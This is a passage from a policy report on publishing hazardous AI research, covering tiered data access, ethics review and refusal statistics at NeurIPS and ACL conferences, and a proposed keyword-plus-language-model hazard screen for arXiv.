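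The authors made none of the molecules and published no list of the new ones. As with the Microsoft study, they made the main decision to withhold information. The format probably made this easier. Journals don't expect a comment article to include the complete methods and data that a research article needs, so the editors didn't have to waive a rule. The authors did not set up a way for vetted scientists to see the withheld information.

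Derek Lowe, a chemist who writes a blog hosted by *Science*, questioned how much the result added to the danger. He doubted that anyone who wanted to cause mass harm would need a new compound, since the known nerve agents are terrible enough. This argument is strong for terrorists, who would have to make and spread the poison whether it was new or old, but weaker for a government that wants an agent that isn't on any inspector's list.

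Another weakness is that the figure of 40,000 counts predictions, and models that predict toxicity make mistakes. Nobody had shown that a laboratory could make most of the new molecules, and readers couldn't check how many were realistic without the list. Tiered access would have let a government chemical defense laboratory examine the molecules and report in general terms how worrying they were.

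Withholding the list also did not keep others from using the idea, which was the easiest part to copy. The authors warned that other people could do something similar with public data and open-source software. The article's value as a warning therefore depended on people in the field acting on it. A long delay would have protected few people, because the toxic-molecule authors had no single group of companies to contact, whereas the Microsoft team could delay its paper until software companies had changed their products.

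### Money, gatekeepers and determined readers

Tiered access looks like the best of the six options for many AI papers, but it is expensive. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on reducing nuclear and biological risks, told the National Academies workshop that academics and small startups don't have the money for such systems. She wanted government funders to support them and journals to align their policies with them. Microsoft could afford an endowment, but a doctoral student with a hazardous model can't. If there is nowhere to host the files, an editor's offer of tiered access amounts to redaction.

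Shared infrastructure would lower the cost, because much of the expense is in setting up a committee, agreements and secure storage, which can be reused for later papers. Alexanian said that IBBIS was already talking to other people with hazardous results from AI and biology about similar arrangements.

IBBIS, which judges the requests, is not independent of the *Science* paper. Its technical lead helped write the paper, and the lead authors' employer pays for the program. A researcher who suspects that the study is wrong has to request the data from people with an interest in its being right. There is no sign that anyone has abused this, and the authors had good reason to choose an organization that understood the material. But a rejected applicant's reply goes back to IBBIS, so a journal that accepts such a scheme could reasonably ask for appeals to go to someone with no part in the paper,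 perhaps a panel that the journal appoints.

Access is also likely to be unequal. The experts who decide whether an institution is recognizable will know some countries' universities better than others. A scientist at a new institute in Lagos may have to explain far more than one at Stanford, although both may need the data to test their own country's DNA screening. Vinson raised equity at the workshop and suggested consulting scientists with fewer resources when designing the rules. Publishing the number of requests and refusals by country would show whether access is unequal. Export law may add to the inequality, since most of the toxins in the study are under export controls. Horvitz doesn't mention those controls when describing the scheme, though they stopped the US advisory board's plan to redact the H5N1 papers.

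Stuart's objection that a determined group can get around the withholding of data is largely correct here. The team built its pipeline from open-source tools, and Wittmann said the team wrote the first paper within a month, so another skilled group could probably do much the same. The authors never claimed otherwise. They asked whether the files would make harm easier, which is mostly a concern with people who have some skill but couldn't build the pipeline themselves or would give up trying.

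The objection applies unevenly to the three tiers. Anyone with the right training can write similar code and generate similar sequences. The screening results are harder to recreate because they depend on the software versions the team tested, which DNA companies have since replaced. The results are therefore also becoming less useful to an attacker, and the authors may be able to declassify them first.

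Controlled access still helps with oversight even if somebody rebuilds the work. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) argues that managing who can use a tool provides a basis for overseeing how they use it. IBBIS will know who holds the sequences and why they said they wanted them. But it would have trouble enforcing a confidentiality agreement against a researcher in another country, and it couldn't recover a leaked file.

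A journal can offer these options only to authors who want to publish in it. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that many people who develop biological AI tools "don't care about publications" and post their models on their own sites instead.

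## How machine-learning conferences handle papers flagged for harm

Developers who ignore journals may still submit to a machine-learning conference. NeurIPS, the best known, received 21,575 submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. Volunteers review the papers within a few weeks, and since 2020 they have been able to flag a paper for ethics review, a separate assessment by people with relevant expertise. The flag is meant for every kind of ethical problem, including biased data and underpaid workers, so hazard screening is only a small part of its purpose.

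### From an impact statement to a code of ethics

For the 2020 conference, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. The organizers also reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, according to *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (2020), a forum post that quotes the call. In one survey, more than 75 percent of respondents who had submitted a paper believed that nobody took the statements into account.

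*A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, argues that researchers have little incentive to be candid about the harm their work could do, so their broader impacts statements lack depth. It suggests that authors cite existing criticism instead. That would help with familiar problems such as face recognition, but it would do little for a new hazard, which the authors may be the first to know about.

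In 2021 NeurIPS moved to a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and societal impact. Authors still complete it, but a separate section on broader impacts is no longer compulsory. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection and that authors should generally be rewarded for openness about possible harm.

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in 2023 and includes the current text in its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference doesn't accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. Under the code, authors should consider foreseeable misuse and add safeguards when releasing models with a high risk of misuse, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. If they find a security flaw in someone's system, they should follow the owner's disclosure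 procedures.

In principle, these rules cover a virus-designing model, a hacking agent and an attack on a chatbot reasonably well, but they don't specifically address cheaper training methods. NeurIPS also expects authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and its code of ethics doesn't explain what to do when that information is itself hazardous. Journal editors left this conflict between reproducibility and safety unresolved in 2003.

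### How a flag works in 2026

At NeurIPS, a flagged paper goes through these steps:

1. Authors complete the checklist and submit the paper.
2. Technical reviewers read it and can flag a major ethical concern. They choose from eight areas, including "safety and security" and "deception and harassment". Area chairs, who each manage a batch of papers, can flag too.
3. Ethics reviewers assess the concern and suggest ways to reduce the risk.
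4. The authors see the comments and can reply, but they can't revise the paper yet.
5. The area chair weighs the ethics comments with the technical reviews and decides with a senior colleague. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the whole process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

A conference may let a flagged paper through unchanged, require revisions for the final version, or refuse it. Ethics reviewers can't refuse a paper themselves. In its call for volunteer ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each to take up to five papers and described the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. It said that past refusals had come with substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

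Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, ethics reviewers check whether the flagged concern is valid, whether the paper raises others, and whether the authors have done enough to address them. A paper can pass even if its authors have not completely resolved the risk.

A reviewer who sees a clear violation can report it directly to the area chair without an ethics reviewer. One of the handbook's examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. In that case the area chair can ask for a revision or reject the paper "with encouragement to submit to another conference". Encouraging resubmission is sensible for most papers, where a missing paragraph is a minor fault, but it is poor advice for a truly hazardous paper because the next conference or journal won't know about the concern.

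As at the biology servers, reviewers may also miss the most hazardous material, because authors submit code and data in a separate file that reviewers don't have to read.

### Other conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology: ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL. Authors now usually submit to a shared system, ACL Rolling Review, and then commit the reviewed paper to one of the conferences. Reviewers and action editors (who do much the same job as area chairs) can flag a paper, but they must give a reason in writing. Ethics chairs then decide which papers need a full ethics review. According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, about 4 percent of all submissions have needed one in the past.

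These conferences explicitly treat misuse as a concern. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* lists dual use among the issues reviewers should look for, and gives a sample review of a system that could expose people as gay or transgender. The sample reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. This response is useful because it covers the part of the work that someone could run. But it depends on the authors keeping their promise, and the guidelines don't explain who would check.

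ICML and ICLR, the other two large general machine-learning conferences, have also let reviewers flag papers for concerns that include harmful uses, and their program chairs make the final decision. At FAccT, a smaller conference on fairness and accountability, the program chairs first study every flagged paper themselves and can then recruit extra reviewers (FAccT 2026).

NeurIPS and the ACL conferences differ mainly in who filters the flags. At ACL Rolling Review, ethics chairs see every flag in a review cycle and can apply one standard, but they work apart from the people who accept papers. An ethics chair for EACL 2026 recalled not meeting the program chairs until after the conference had sent out its decisions.

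### How many papers conferences refuse

The figures below come from the organizers' own reports. The 2020 NeurIPS figures are from the program chairs, as quoted in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer-science blog. The later NeurIPS figures are from *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), and a post by the 2023 ethics chairs (NeurIPS, 2023). Most of the ACL figures are from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that ethics chairs fill in for their successors. A dash marks a figure missing from these reports.

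| Conference | Submissions | Flagged | Given an ethics review | Refused on ethical grounds, or recommended for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 | – | 13 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 250 | 1 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 (4.4% or 4.6%) | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | – | – |
| EMNLP 2020 | – | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 1,797 | 156 (8.7%) | 113 | 4 |
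| ACL 2021 | 3,350 | 247 (7.4%) | 195 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2022 | – | 150 | 44 | 0 |
| EMNLP 2023 | – | 83 | 83 | 2 |
| ACL 2024 | – | 391 | 56 | 4 |
| EMNLP 2024 | – | 369 | 73 | – |
| ACL 2025 | – | 262 | 154 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 | – | 98 | 49 | 0 |

The 2021 submission totals for NAACL and ACL come from NAACL's *Paper Review Process* (2021) and the ACL program chairs' report (2021). The two figures for NeurIPS 2022 come from posts written a year apart, and neither post explains why they differ. The table omits EMNLP 2021, whose entry shows more conditional acceptances than papers reviewed. The entry for EMNLP 2023 lists two refusals, but its chairs said they ultimately rejected no papers for ethical reasons.

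Conferences almost never refuse a paper on ethical grounds. NeurIPS refused one of 9,122 main-track papers in 2021, and about one in 2,400 the year before. The 2020 figure covers only papers that had impressed the technical reviewers, because the organizers didn't send the others for ethics review. The highest rate that can be calculated from these reports is NAACL's in 2021, at about one submission in 450, and some of those papers also failed on technical grounds.

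An ethics committee's recommendation to refuse a paper may not be binding. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) tracked the papers that its ethics committee had reviewed. The committee recommended refusing four, but only one of those was committed to ACL, which rejected it. Authors could revise the other three or take them elsewhere. ACL accepted three of the seven papers with serious issues that were committed to it.

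The counts, however, leave out papers rejected on ethical grounds during ordinary review. The NeurIPS scoring scale lists unaddressed ethical considerations as a reason for the lowest score. In 2021 an ACL area chair rejected a paper on ethical grounds during normal review, and the ethics committee let the decision stand. Bengio and colleagues found that NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions. Ethical concerns may explain some of that gap, but reviewers also flagged papers simply because they disliked them.

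### What the flags concern

Reviewers flag papers about data and fairness much more often than papers about misuse. At NeurIPS 2023 they flagged 395 main-track papers, some for several reasons. They flagged 122 (31 percent) for discrimination and bias, 91 (23 percent) for privacy and security, 83 (21 percent) for poor evaluation of data or algorithms, and 76 (19 percent) for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", the area closest to misuse. The ethics chairs' post gives higher percentages because it divides by the previous year's total.

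Even those 76 papers weren't all potential tools for attackers, since the organizers gave human rights concerns as examples for the area. Security shared a heading with privacy, and the example there was consent, so a reviewer worried about a hacking agent had no obvious category to choose. By 2024 NeurIPS had made "safety and security" a separate area, with the misuse of autonomous weapons among its examples. Counts from the newer form would be much more informative about hazards if the organizers published them.

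Bengio and colleagues described the problems that came up most often in 2021, including models that could generate fake content for misinformation campaigns, surveillance by face or voice, and data sets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. Some authors had attacked AI systems in public use without properly informing the owners before publication. The list did not include pathogen or chemical weapon design, perhaps because few such papers were submitted to NeurIPS.

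Attacks have since become a larger concern and were one of three prominent themes in the ACL 2024 ethics committee's work. The committee recommended that researchers notify companies of a weakness before publishing it and give them a chance to fix it, as security researchers do. Conferences are well placed to ask for this because a reviewer who knows the field can easily tell whether an attack works on a current product, and advance notice is a standard remedy.

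### Flags that reviewers miss or misuse

Whether a paper gets flagged depends heavily on who reviews it. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. A paper flagged by one committee therefore had about a 13 percent chance of being flagged by the other. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But a screen this inconsistent would miss most of the papers it was meant to catch.

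Ethics reviewers also often disagreed. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both saw an ethical issue in about 39 percent of cases, neither did in about 35 percent, and they disagreed in the other 26 percent. As in biosecurity review, the outcome for a paper can depend on which experts review it.

At NeurIPS 2022, reviewers couldn't add their own comments to a flag, and they flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category. The ethics chairs went through these papers by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. In the conference's separate track for data sets, 31 of the 81 flagged papers had confirmed problems. The ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four of them, but the track chairs made the final decision.

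ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to justify ethics flags, but Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrived without a real justification, often with "N/A" in the box. Others were flagged only because they lacked an ethics section, which is optional. At ACL 2024, the chairs thought that 75 of 391 flagged papers, about one in five, needed a full ethics review.

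The papers that nobody flags are harder to count. In 2021 and 2022 the NeurIPS organizers found some by searching submissions for terms such as the names of withdrawn data sets or words associated with surveillance. This method is worth copying for hazard screening because it doesn't depend on reviewers noticing a problem. Like the microbiology society's keyword search, it would probably find papers on named pathogens much more reliably than papers on hacking. The organizers searched late in the review process, and Bengio and colleagues advised future organizers to search early.

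### What a revision can still change

NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints under their own names before or during review. Ethics reviewers usually start only after technical reviewers have flagged a paper. In 2026 their main review period ran from 6 to 20 July, with emergency reviews until 13 August. A preprint posted on the day of submission would have been public for weeks by the start of that period.

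To protect anonymity, NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for preprints of the papers they are assessing, and ethics reviews generally follow the same rule. An ethics reviewer may therefore recommend removing a dangerous detail without knowing whether it is already on arXiv. The program chairs know who the authors are and could look, but the published procedure doesn't include this step. In a few minutes, they could find out whether redaction was still worth demanding.

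A conference can require authors to remove details from its official version of a paper, but arXiv keeps earlier versions readable, so this protects little once a preprint is out. A revision can still help if the authors haven't yet released everything. They can withhold the model weights, limit who gets the code, or notify the company whose product they attacked. Bengio and colleagues reported that ethics reviewers sometimes recommended restricting the distribution of data or code. Authors may agree to this more readily than to changing the paper, since it doesn't weaken the result they want credit for.

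More often, reviewers ask authors to add discussion. In 2021, many recommended only that authors reflect on the issue and discuss it in the paper. One set of conditions that NAACL (2021) published as a template includes the question "What kinds of malicious use possibilities should regulators be aware of?" This is a good question for a face-recognition paper, but for a hazardous paper, an honest answer in the final version could give attackers ideas, and the method needed to carry them out would still be in the text. The authors could answer the chairs privately instead.

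A conference has the most influence over papers it wants to accept, because authors will do a good deal to keep a conditional acceptance but have no obligation to the conference once it rejects their paper. All eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally on ethical grounds in 2021 eventually met their conditions. At ACL that year, the ethics committee rechecked the final versions, and the conference would reject any paper that fell short, according to ACL's *Ethics FAQ* (2021).

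After publication, NeurIPS can still investigate a breach of its code, revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' institutions. These penalties might deter researchers who care about their reputation.

### Effects on researchers' habits

The better argument for conference ethics review is that it may change what researchers do before they submit. It reaches computer scientists at the venues they care about most, through colleagues who understand their work. A reviewer who builds AI agents is much more likely to recognize a dangerous agent than an arXiv moderator from another field or a biologist at a journal. The ethics chairs of NAACL 2021 hoped that reviewers would eventually consider social impact as routinely as clarity.

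Some evidence suggests that authors' habits have changed. About 16 percent of the long papers at ACL 2021 had a section on ethics or social impact, and 23 percent did the next year. But a section is easy to add, and the count doesn't show whether authors changed their research or release plans. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own reviews, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus. This may be the most valuable effect for hazardous papers, because a laboratory can review its work before the preprint appears. However, Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS process themselves, and they gave no figures on what the laboratories' reviews stopped.

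Authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews at NeurIPS in 2021, though some told the organizers that the reviews had led them to make significant improvements. Some authors probably didn't reply because their reviewers had found nothing wrong.

Better training might make the flags more reliable. ACL members asked for it in a 2022 survey, and the association accepted a tutorial with practice in ethics review for its 2025 conference, according to ACL's *2025Q1 Reports* (2025). A few hours of teaching could plausibly reduce blank or mistaken flags, but it is less likely to prepare a specialist in language models to judge a toxin-design tool, so organizers would still need a biosecurity expert to consult.

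Even trained reviewers have little time. The *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* call for at least two to three weeks for ethics review. In 2025, ACL's schedule gave program chairs as little as 48 hours between receiving the ethics recommendations and notifying authors, according to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*. That is enough time to reject a paper or set a simple condition, but not to consult a security agency or arrange tiered access, which took the Microsoft team many months.

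After trying ethics review at NAACL 2021, the program chairs called it highly valuable but "very difficult to execute well in its current form" in their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). They objected to making ethical decisions at the last minute and didn't think a conference program committee was the best group to ensure that research met ethical standards. They wanted as much of the review as possible to take place before authors submit.

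## How a hazard screen for arXiv would work

arXiv has between 6 and 78 hours to look at a paper before announcing it, and a hazard screen would have to do most of its work in that time. The experts who could recognize a dangerous paper are too few to read every submission. A practical screen would use cheap checks to choose a small number of papers for them, in four steps:

1. A word filter picks out submissions that contain certain terms.
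2. A language model scores those submissions against a written rubric.
3. A human expert reads the ones with high scores.
4. arXiv posts the paper, holds it, or refers the authors elsewhere.

Papers that the filter, the model or the expert clears would go through ordinary moderation and appear on time.

### The word filter

A word filter needs almost no computing power, gives the same answer every time and lets anyone see why it picked a paper. But its results depend almost entirely on the list of words. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tried three lists on a collection of coronavirus research papers. A short, precise list removed 0.46 percent of the papers, and a list that combined all the terms removed 70.40 percent. They were cleaning training data for AI models, where losing a harmless paper matters little. On a preprint server,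 the long list would send most coronavirus papers to the next step.

A short keyword list, like the microbiology society's keyword search, would work much better for pathogens, toxins and chemical weapons than for hacking agents or chatbot attacks. For the last two topics, arXiv could send the model every paper in its artificial intelligence category or its cryptography and security category, whatever words the paper contains.

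arXiv could also drop the filter and have the model read every abstract. That would probably cost much less than the experts' time, even at 40,000 abstracts a month. However, the filter also prevents false alarms, because a geometry paper that never reaches the model can't get a mistaken high score. A word list for the whole server, plus a direct route for a few categories, seems the best compromise.

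### The language model

Language models can apply written criteria without special training for the task. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) compared how well 11 of them sorted materials-science papers, and notes that most studies of this kind use only titles and abstracts. An abstract usually shows what a paper is about, but the most hazardous part may be in an appendix. arXiv has the whole manuscript, so it could run the model on abstracts first and then on the full text of any paper that scores high. This would miss hazardous papers with harmless-looking abstracts, but they should be uncommon because authors normally put their most impressive result in the abstract.

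arXiv would also have to choose between a commercial model and an open-weight one. The commercial model may well score better, but arXiv would be sending unpublished manuscripts to a company that could be a competitor of the authors' employer. An open-weight model can run on arXiv's own computers. Since moderators must already keep submissions confidential, the open-weight model is the safer choice unless it turns out to be much worse.

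The instructions need a rule for doubtful cases. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of research on harmful AI output, used a model to sort 3,087 titles and abstracts. The researchers told the model to keep any paper it was unsure about, and four of them made the final decisions. That rule works well when a researcher can discard a wrongly kept paper in a few minutes. But arXiv receives that many papers in about three days, so if a screening model kept even one harmless paper in a hundred to be safe, experts would have hundreds of extra papers to review each month.

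### A trial on bioRxiv

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, May 2026) applied the first two steps to papers that bioRxiv had already posted. It collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. Its word list came from the 2024 US policy and from the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The filter kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 percent.

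The team took the latest 1,000 of these and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score each one on 17 criteria. Nine criteria followed the categories of dual-use research of concern, and three followed the definition of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The team wrote the other five, which it called governance criteria, to measure how much usable technical detail an abstract reveals. Scores ran from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence). The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time so that the order would not affect the result. The team flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion.

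The screen flagged 232 papers: 142 under the pandemic criteria, 114 under the dual-use criteria and 53 under the governance criteria, with 13 papers reaching the threshold in all three groups. The most common dual-use flag, on 3.5 percent of the papers, was for a change in the range of species a pathogen can infect.

If the model flagged the rest of the 2,361 papers at the same rate, it would flag about 550 in two years, or about five a week. This estimate is rough, because the latest 1,000 papers are not a random sample, and an outbreak could easily have filled those months with papers on one virus. Still, two or three experts could handle five papers a week.

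A flag meant that an abstract clearly matched a category, not that the paper was dangerous. One preprint that scored above 3 on three criteria was about how a bat coronavirus might spread to people. Its purpose was public health, and the journal *PLOS Pathogens* published it in 2026. All 232 papers had also passed bioRxiv's screening, so a volunteer biologist had presumably considered whether each could harm the public. The volunteers may have missed some real hazards, but they probably understood most of these papers and found them acceptable. The study can't show how the model would treat papers that bioRxiv refused, because those were never posted.

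The scores also varied between runs. The team measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when repeated scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 criteria. By the usual convention, 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for reliable ones. Eight criteria reached the lower mark and none reached the higher. The lowest values were for two governance criteria, on ways to make or obtain a dangerous agent (0.33) and on details relevant to weapons (0.40). A hazard screen most needs consistent scores on these two criteria. The model had only abstracts, which rarely contain such details, so its scores were probably guesses based on hints.

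Alpha measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Experts did not check the flags on a large scale, so the study does not report what share of flags were right or what share of hazardous papers the pipeline missed.

The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave the same 1,000 papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.162 from GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 average is odd because it implies about 20 points per paper across the 17 criteria, while the study's charts show that most scores were zero. It may be an average over something narrower. In any case, arXiv couldn't keep a threshold of 3 when it changed models and would have to set a new one each time. The study also labels several criteria differently in its definitions and its reliability results, which makes it hard to match every alpha to a question.

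### Why arXiv papers scored almost nothing

As a control, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random arXiv papers, which averaged 0.001. That is between 4 and 13 points in total across all 500 papers and 17 criteria, out of a possible 42,500. A set of 500 bioRxiv papers that the word filter had excluded averaged 0.020.

This is a good result for a biological screen, because it shows that the model doesn't give points to irrelevant papers. But it provides almost no evidence about how many hazardous papers arXiv has, because the rubric covers only pathogens, toxins and other dangerous agents. A tool for breaking into hospital networks would score zero on every criterion, and so would a working attack on a chatbot or a cheap way to train a powerful model.

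The sample was also too small. If one arXiv paper in 5,000 were hazardous, a random sample of 500 would contain none about 90 percent of the time, so even a perfect rubric would probably have found nothing.

### A rubric for AI hazards

A screen for arXiv needs a line for each kind of AI hazard. The bioRxiv model was least consistent when estimating how much usable detail an abstract held, so the draft lines below cover things a reader can point to in a manuscript. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "can't tell", which should be easier to apply consistently than a 0-to-5 scale.

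| Hazard | Flag the paper if | Can a moderator judge this from the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Design of biological or chemical agents | It presents a model, method or data set that proposes agents able to harm people, animals or crops, or helps such agents escape detection or treatment, and readers can obtain it | Partly: the purpose is usually plain, but whether the designs would work is a question for an expert |
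| Cyberattacks | It releases a tool that attacks real software with little human help, or includes a working attack on a flaw that nobody has repaired | Mostly, if the moderator knows computer security |
| Attacks on AI systems | It prints a working attack on a product in public use, and doesn't state that the developer has had notice and time to respond | Yes |
| Cheaper training | It greatly reduces the computing needed to build a model that another line would flag | No |

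The line on attacks is the easiest to check because a moderator only has to find a statement that the developer was told about the attack. If it is missing, the moderator can ask the authors, who can often fix this by emailing the developer. Checking that the statement is true takes longer, but few researchers would lie about something the developer could publicly deny.

When a paper presents a tool for cyberattacks, a moderator can see whether the authors have released their code and whether they have reported the flaws they found. It is harder to judge how much the tool adds to what attackers already have. If the moderator can't tell, the paper should go to a security expert.

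The biological line would produce the most "can't tell" answers. The Microsoft team's 2024 preprint on DNA screening would probably pass because the team withheld the redesigned sequences and the code. The preprint on AI-designed bacteriophages is harder to judge because a moderator could reasonably answer "no" where an expert would hesitate.

A separate criterion for cheaper training wouldn't be useful. A moderator can easily spot a tenfold saving in a table, but can't tell from the paper who will use it. The draft therefore covers efficiency papers only when the cheaper model would itself be hazardous. Most efficiency papers would pass, perhaps including a few that matter a great deal.

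Most moderators couldn't apply even these four lines themselves. Physics Today reports that arXiv has some 300 volunteers, and that Ralph Wijers spent about 30 seconds on each paper when he moderated high-energy astrophysics and had no more than half an hour a day for the work. The model would have to answer the questions first and show the moderator or expert the passage that supports each answer.

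### How many flags would be false

Suppose arXiv receives 25,000 papers a month and five of them are hazardous. Both numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows the true value of the second. A screen with a sensitivity of 80 percent would flag four of the five. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it would also flag about 250 of the 24,995 harmless papers. Only 4 of the 254 flagged papers would be hazardous, a precision of 1.6 percent. At half an hour per paper, experts would need 127 hours a month to read them all.

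At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the screen flags about 25 harmless papers, precision rises to nearly 14 percent, and the experts need less than 15 hours.

arXiv's real volume is higher. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) gives 270,685 submissions for January to September 2026, an average of about 30,000 a month, and Boboris gives 40,363 for September alone. The table assumes throughout that one paper in 5,000 is hazardous.

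| Papers a month | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (assumed) | 1% | 4 | 250 | 1.6% | 127 |
| 25,000 (assumed) | 0.1% | 4 | 25 | 14% | 15 |
| 30,076 (2026 average) | 1% | 5 | 301 | 1.6% | 153 |
| 30,076 (2026 average) | 0.1% | 5 | 30 | 14% | 17 |
| 40,363 (September 2026) | 1% | 6 | 404 | 1.6% | 205 |
| 40,363 (September 2026) | 0.1% | 6 | 40 | 14% | 23 |

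The number of submissions affects the workload but not the precision. Catching more of the hazardous papers would barely improve precision. A screen that caught all five but also flagged 1 percent of the harmless papers would have a precision of only 2 percent. For half the flags to be right, the screen could flag only about one harmless paper in 6,250.

A false-positive rate of 1 percent is realistic for the kind of screen tested on bioRxiv. The 550 flags estimated for that server are about 1 percent of its 52,713 preprints, and the false-positive rate would be about the same if nearly all the flagged preprints were harmless. On arXiv, the rate would probably be much lower for pure mathematics and much higher for computer security, where harmless papers often look like hazardous ones.

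The two-step design also limits sensitivity, because an expert sees only the papers that both steps select. If the filter keeps 90 percent of hazardous papers and the model flags 90 percent of those, the screen catches 81 percent. Assuming 80 percent sensitivity is therefore fairly generous. arXiv could lower the false-positive rate by requiring two different models to agree, but that would reduce sensitivity further.

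To be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, arXiv would have to run the screen on about 3,000 papers that experts had judged harmless and get no flags. Sensitivity is harder to measure. On the assumed numbers, a year of submissions contains only about 60 hazardous papers, and experts would have to read every submission to find them all. In practice, arXiv would have to test the screen on known hazardous papers from earlier years, which are probably easier to recognize than new ones.

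Only 1.6 percent of flagged papers would be hazardous, but reviewing them all would take 127 hours a month, which is less than one full-time job at an organization with nearly 30 staff. At 30 seconds a paper, moderators already spend about 208 hours on their ordinary check of 25,000 papers. Boredom is the larger problem, because an expert who dismisses more than 60 harmless papers for each hazardous one will soon expect every flag to be false and may miss the real one. This is a better reason than the review time to aim for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

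### Post, hold or refer

arXiv would need a small panel with at least a biologist, a chemist, a computer-security specialist and someone who builds AI models, because no single expert could judge both a virus-design model and an attack on hospital software. arXiv would use the screening model's answers to the rubric to choose who reads a paper first. Half an hour is enough to dismiss most false flags, but a hazardous paper could take days and require a second opinion.

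The expert's question should be narrow, since biosecurity reviewers seem to agree more easily on concrete, immediate risks. For example, arXiv could ask the expert what the paper would let a reader do that public information does not already allow. For most papers flagged by mistake, the answer would be "nothing much", and arXiv would post them.

A hold makes sense when the authors can remove the danger, for example by giving a developer time to fix a chatbot, moving a file to a repository with tiered access, or cutting an appendix. Redaction is effective only before arXiv posts the paper, when the redacted text can still become version 1.

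If a paper would remain hazardous after any reasonable cut, arXiv could refer its authors to a journal with real dual-use review, or to a body such as IBBIS that controls access to sensitive data. Smith and Sandbrink (2022) warn in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* that researchers with fabricated or poorly documented data might invent security concerns to avoid sharing it. So whoever holds the withheld files should let referees check them.

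arXiv also needs a rule for when no expert answers in time. If it posts the paper anyway, a hazard can slip out over a holiday weekend. If it keeps holding the paper, authors of harmless papers pay for the panel's slowness. A reasonable compromise would be to hold flagged papers for up to five working days and then post them unless a named member of staff has decided otherwise. For a suspected pathogen-design paper, the hold should continue until someone has read it, because a mistake could be so much worse.

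### Sharing flags between servers

A screen on arXiv alone would leave authors free to try another server. To address this, Smith and Sandbrink proposed in 2022 that if one server flagged an article as potentially concerning, the others could agree not to post it until it had been through appropriate peer review. They thought this feasible because there are far fewer prominent preprint servers than journals, naming bioRxiv, medRxiv, arXiv, OSF Preprints and preprints.org.

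Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that arXiv hosted after bioRxiv had refused it because of public-health concerns. Four years later, Sharma and colleagues still listed researchers' ability to send their work to a server with looser checks as one weakness of preprint screening. arXiv could take part in screening without many new procedures, since it already requires proof of peer review for survey articles in computer science.

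The weakest part of the proposal is its remedy, peer review, which is a poor test for misuse unless the journal has its own dual-use review. Review at a machine-learning conference would also count under arXiv's existing rule, although the reviewers might never open the appendix that worried the first server's screeners.

A shared flag also makes mistakes more harmful. When one server wrongly refuses a harmless paper today, the authors can post it elsewhere the same week. Under the proposal, they would have to wait for a journal, often for months. Servers also apply different standards. According to Smith and Sandbrink, medRxiv historically declined work on pathogens with pandemic potential, but accepted studies of the COVID-19 virus during the pandemic because scientists needed the information quickly. If bioRxiv had recorded its refusal of the natural-selection paper as a concern about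 harm, other servers might have had to turn the economist away too.

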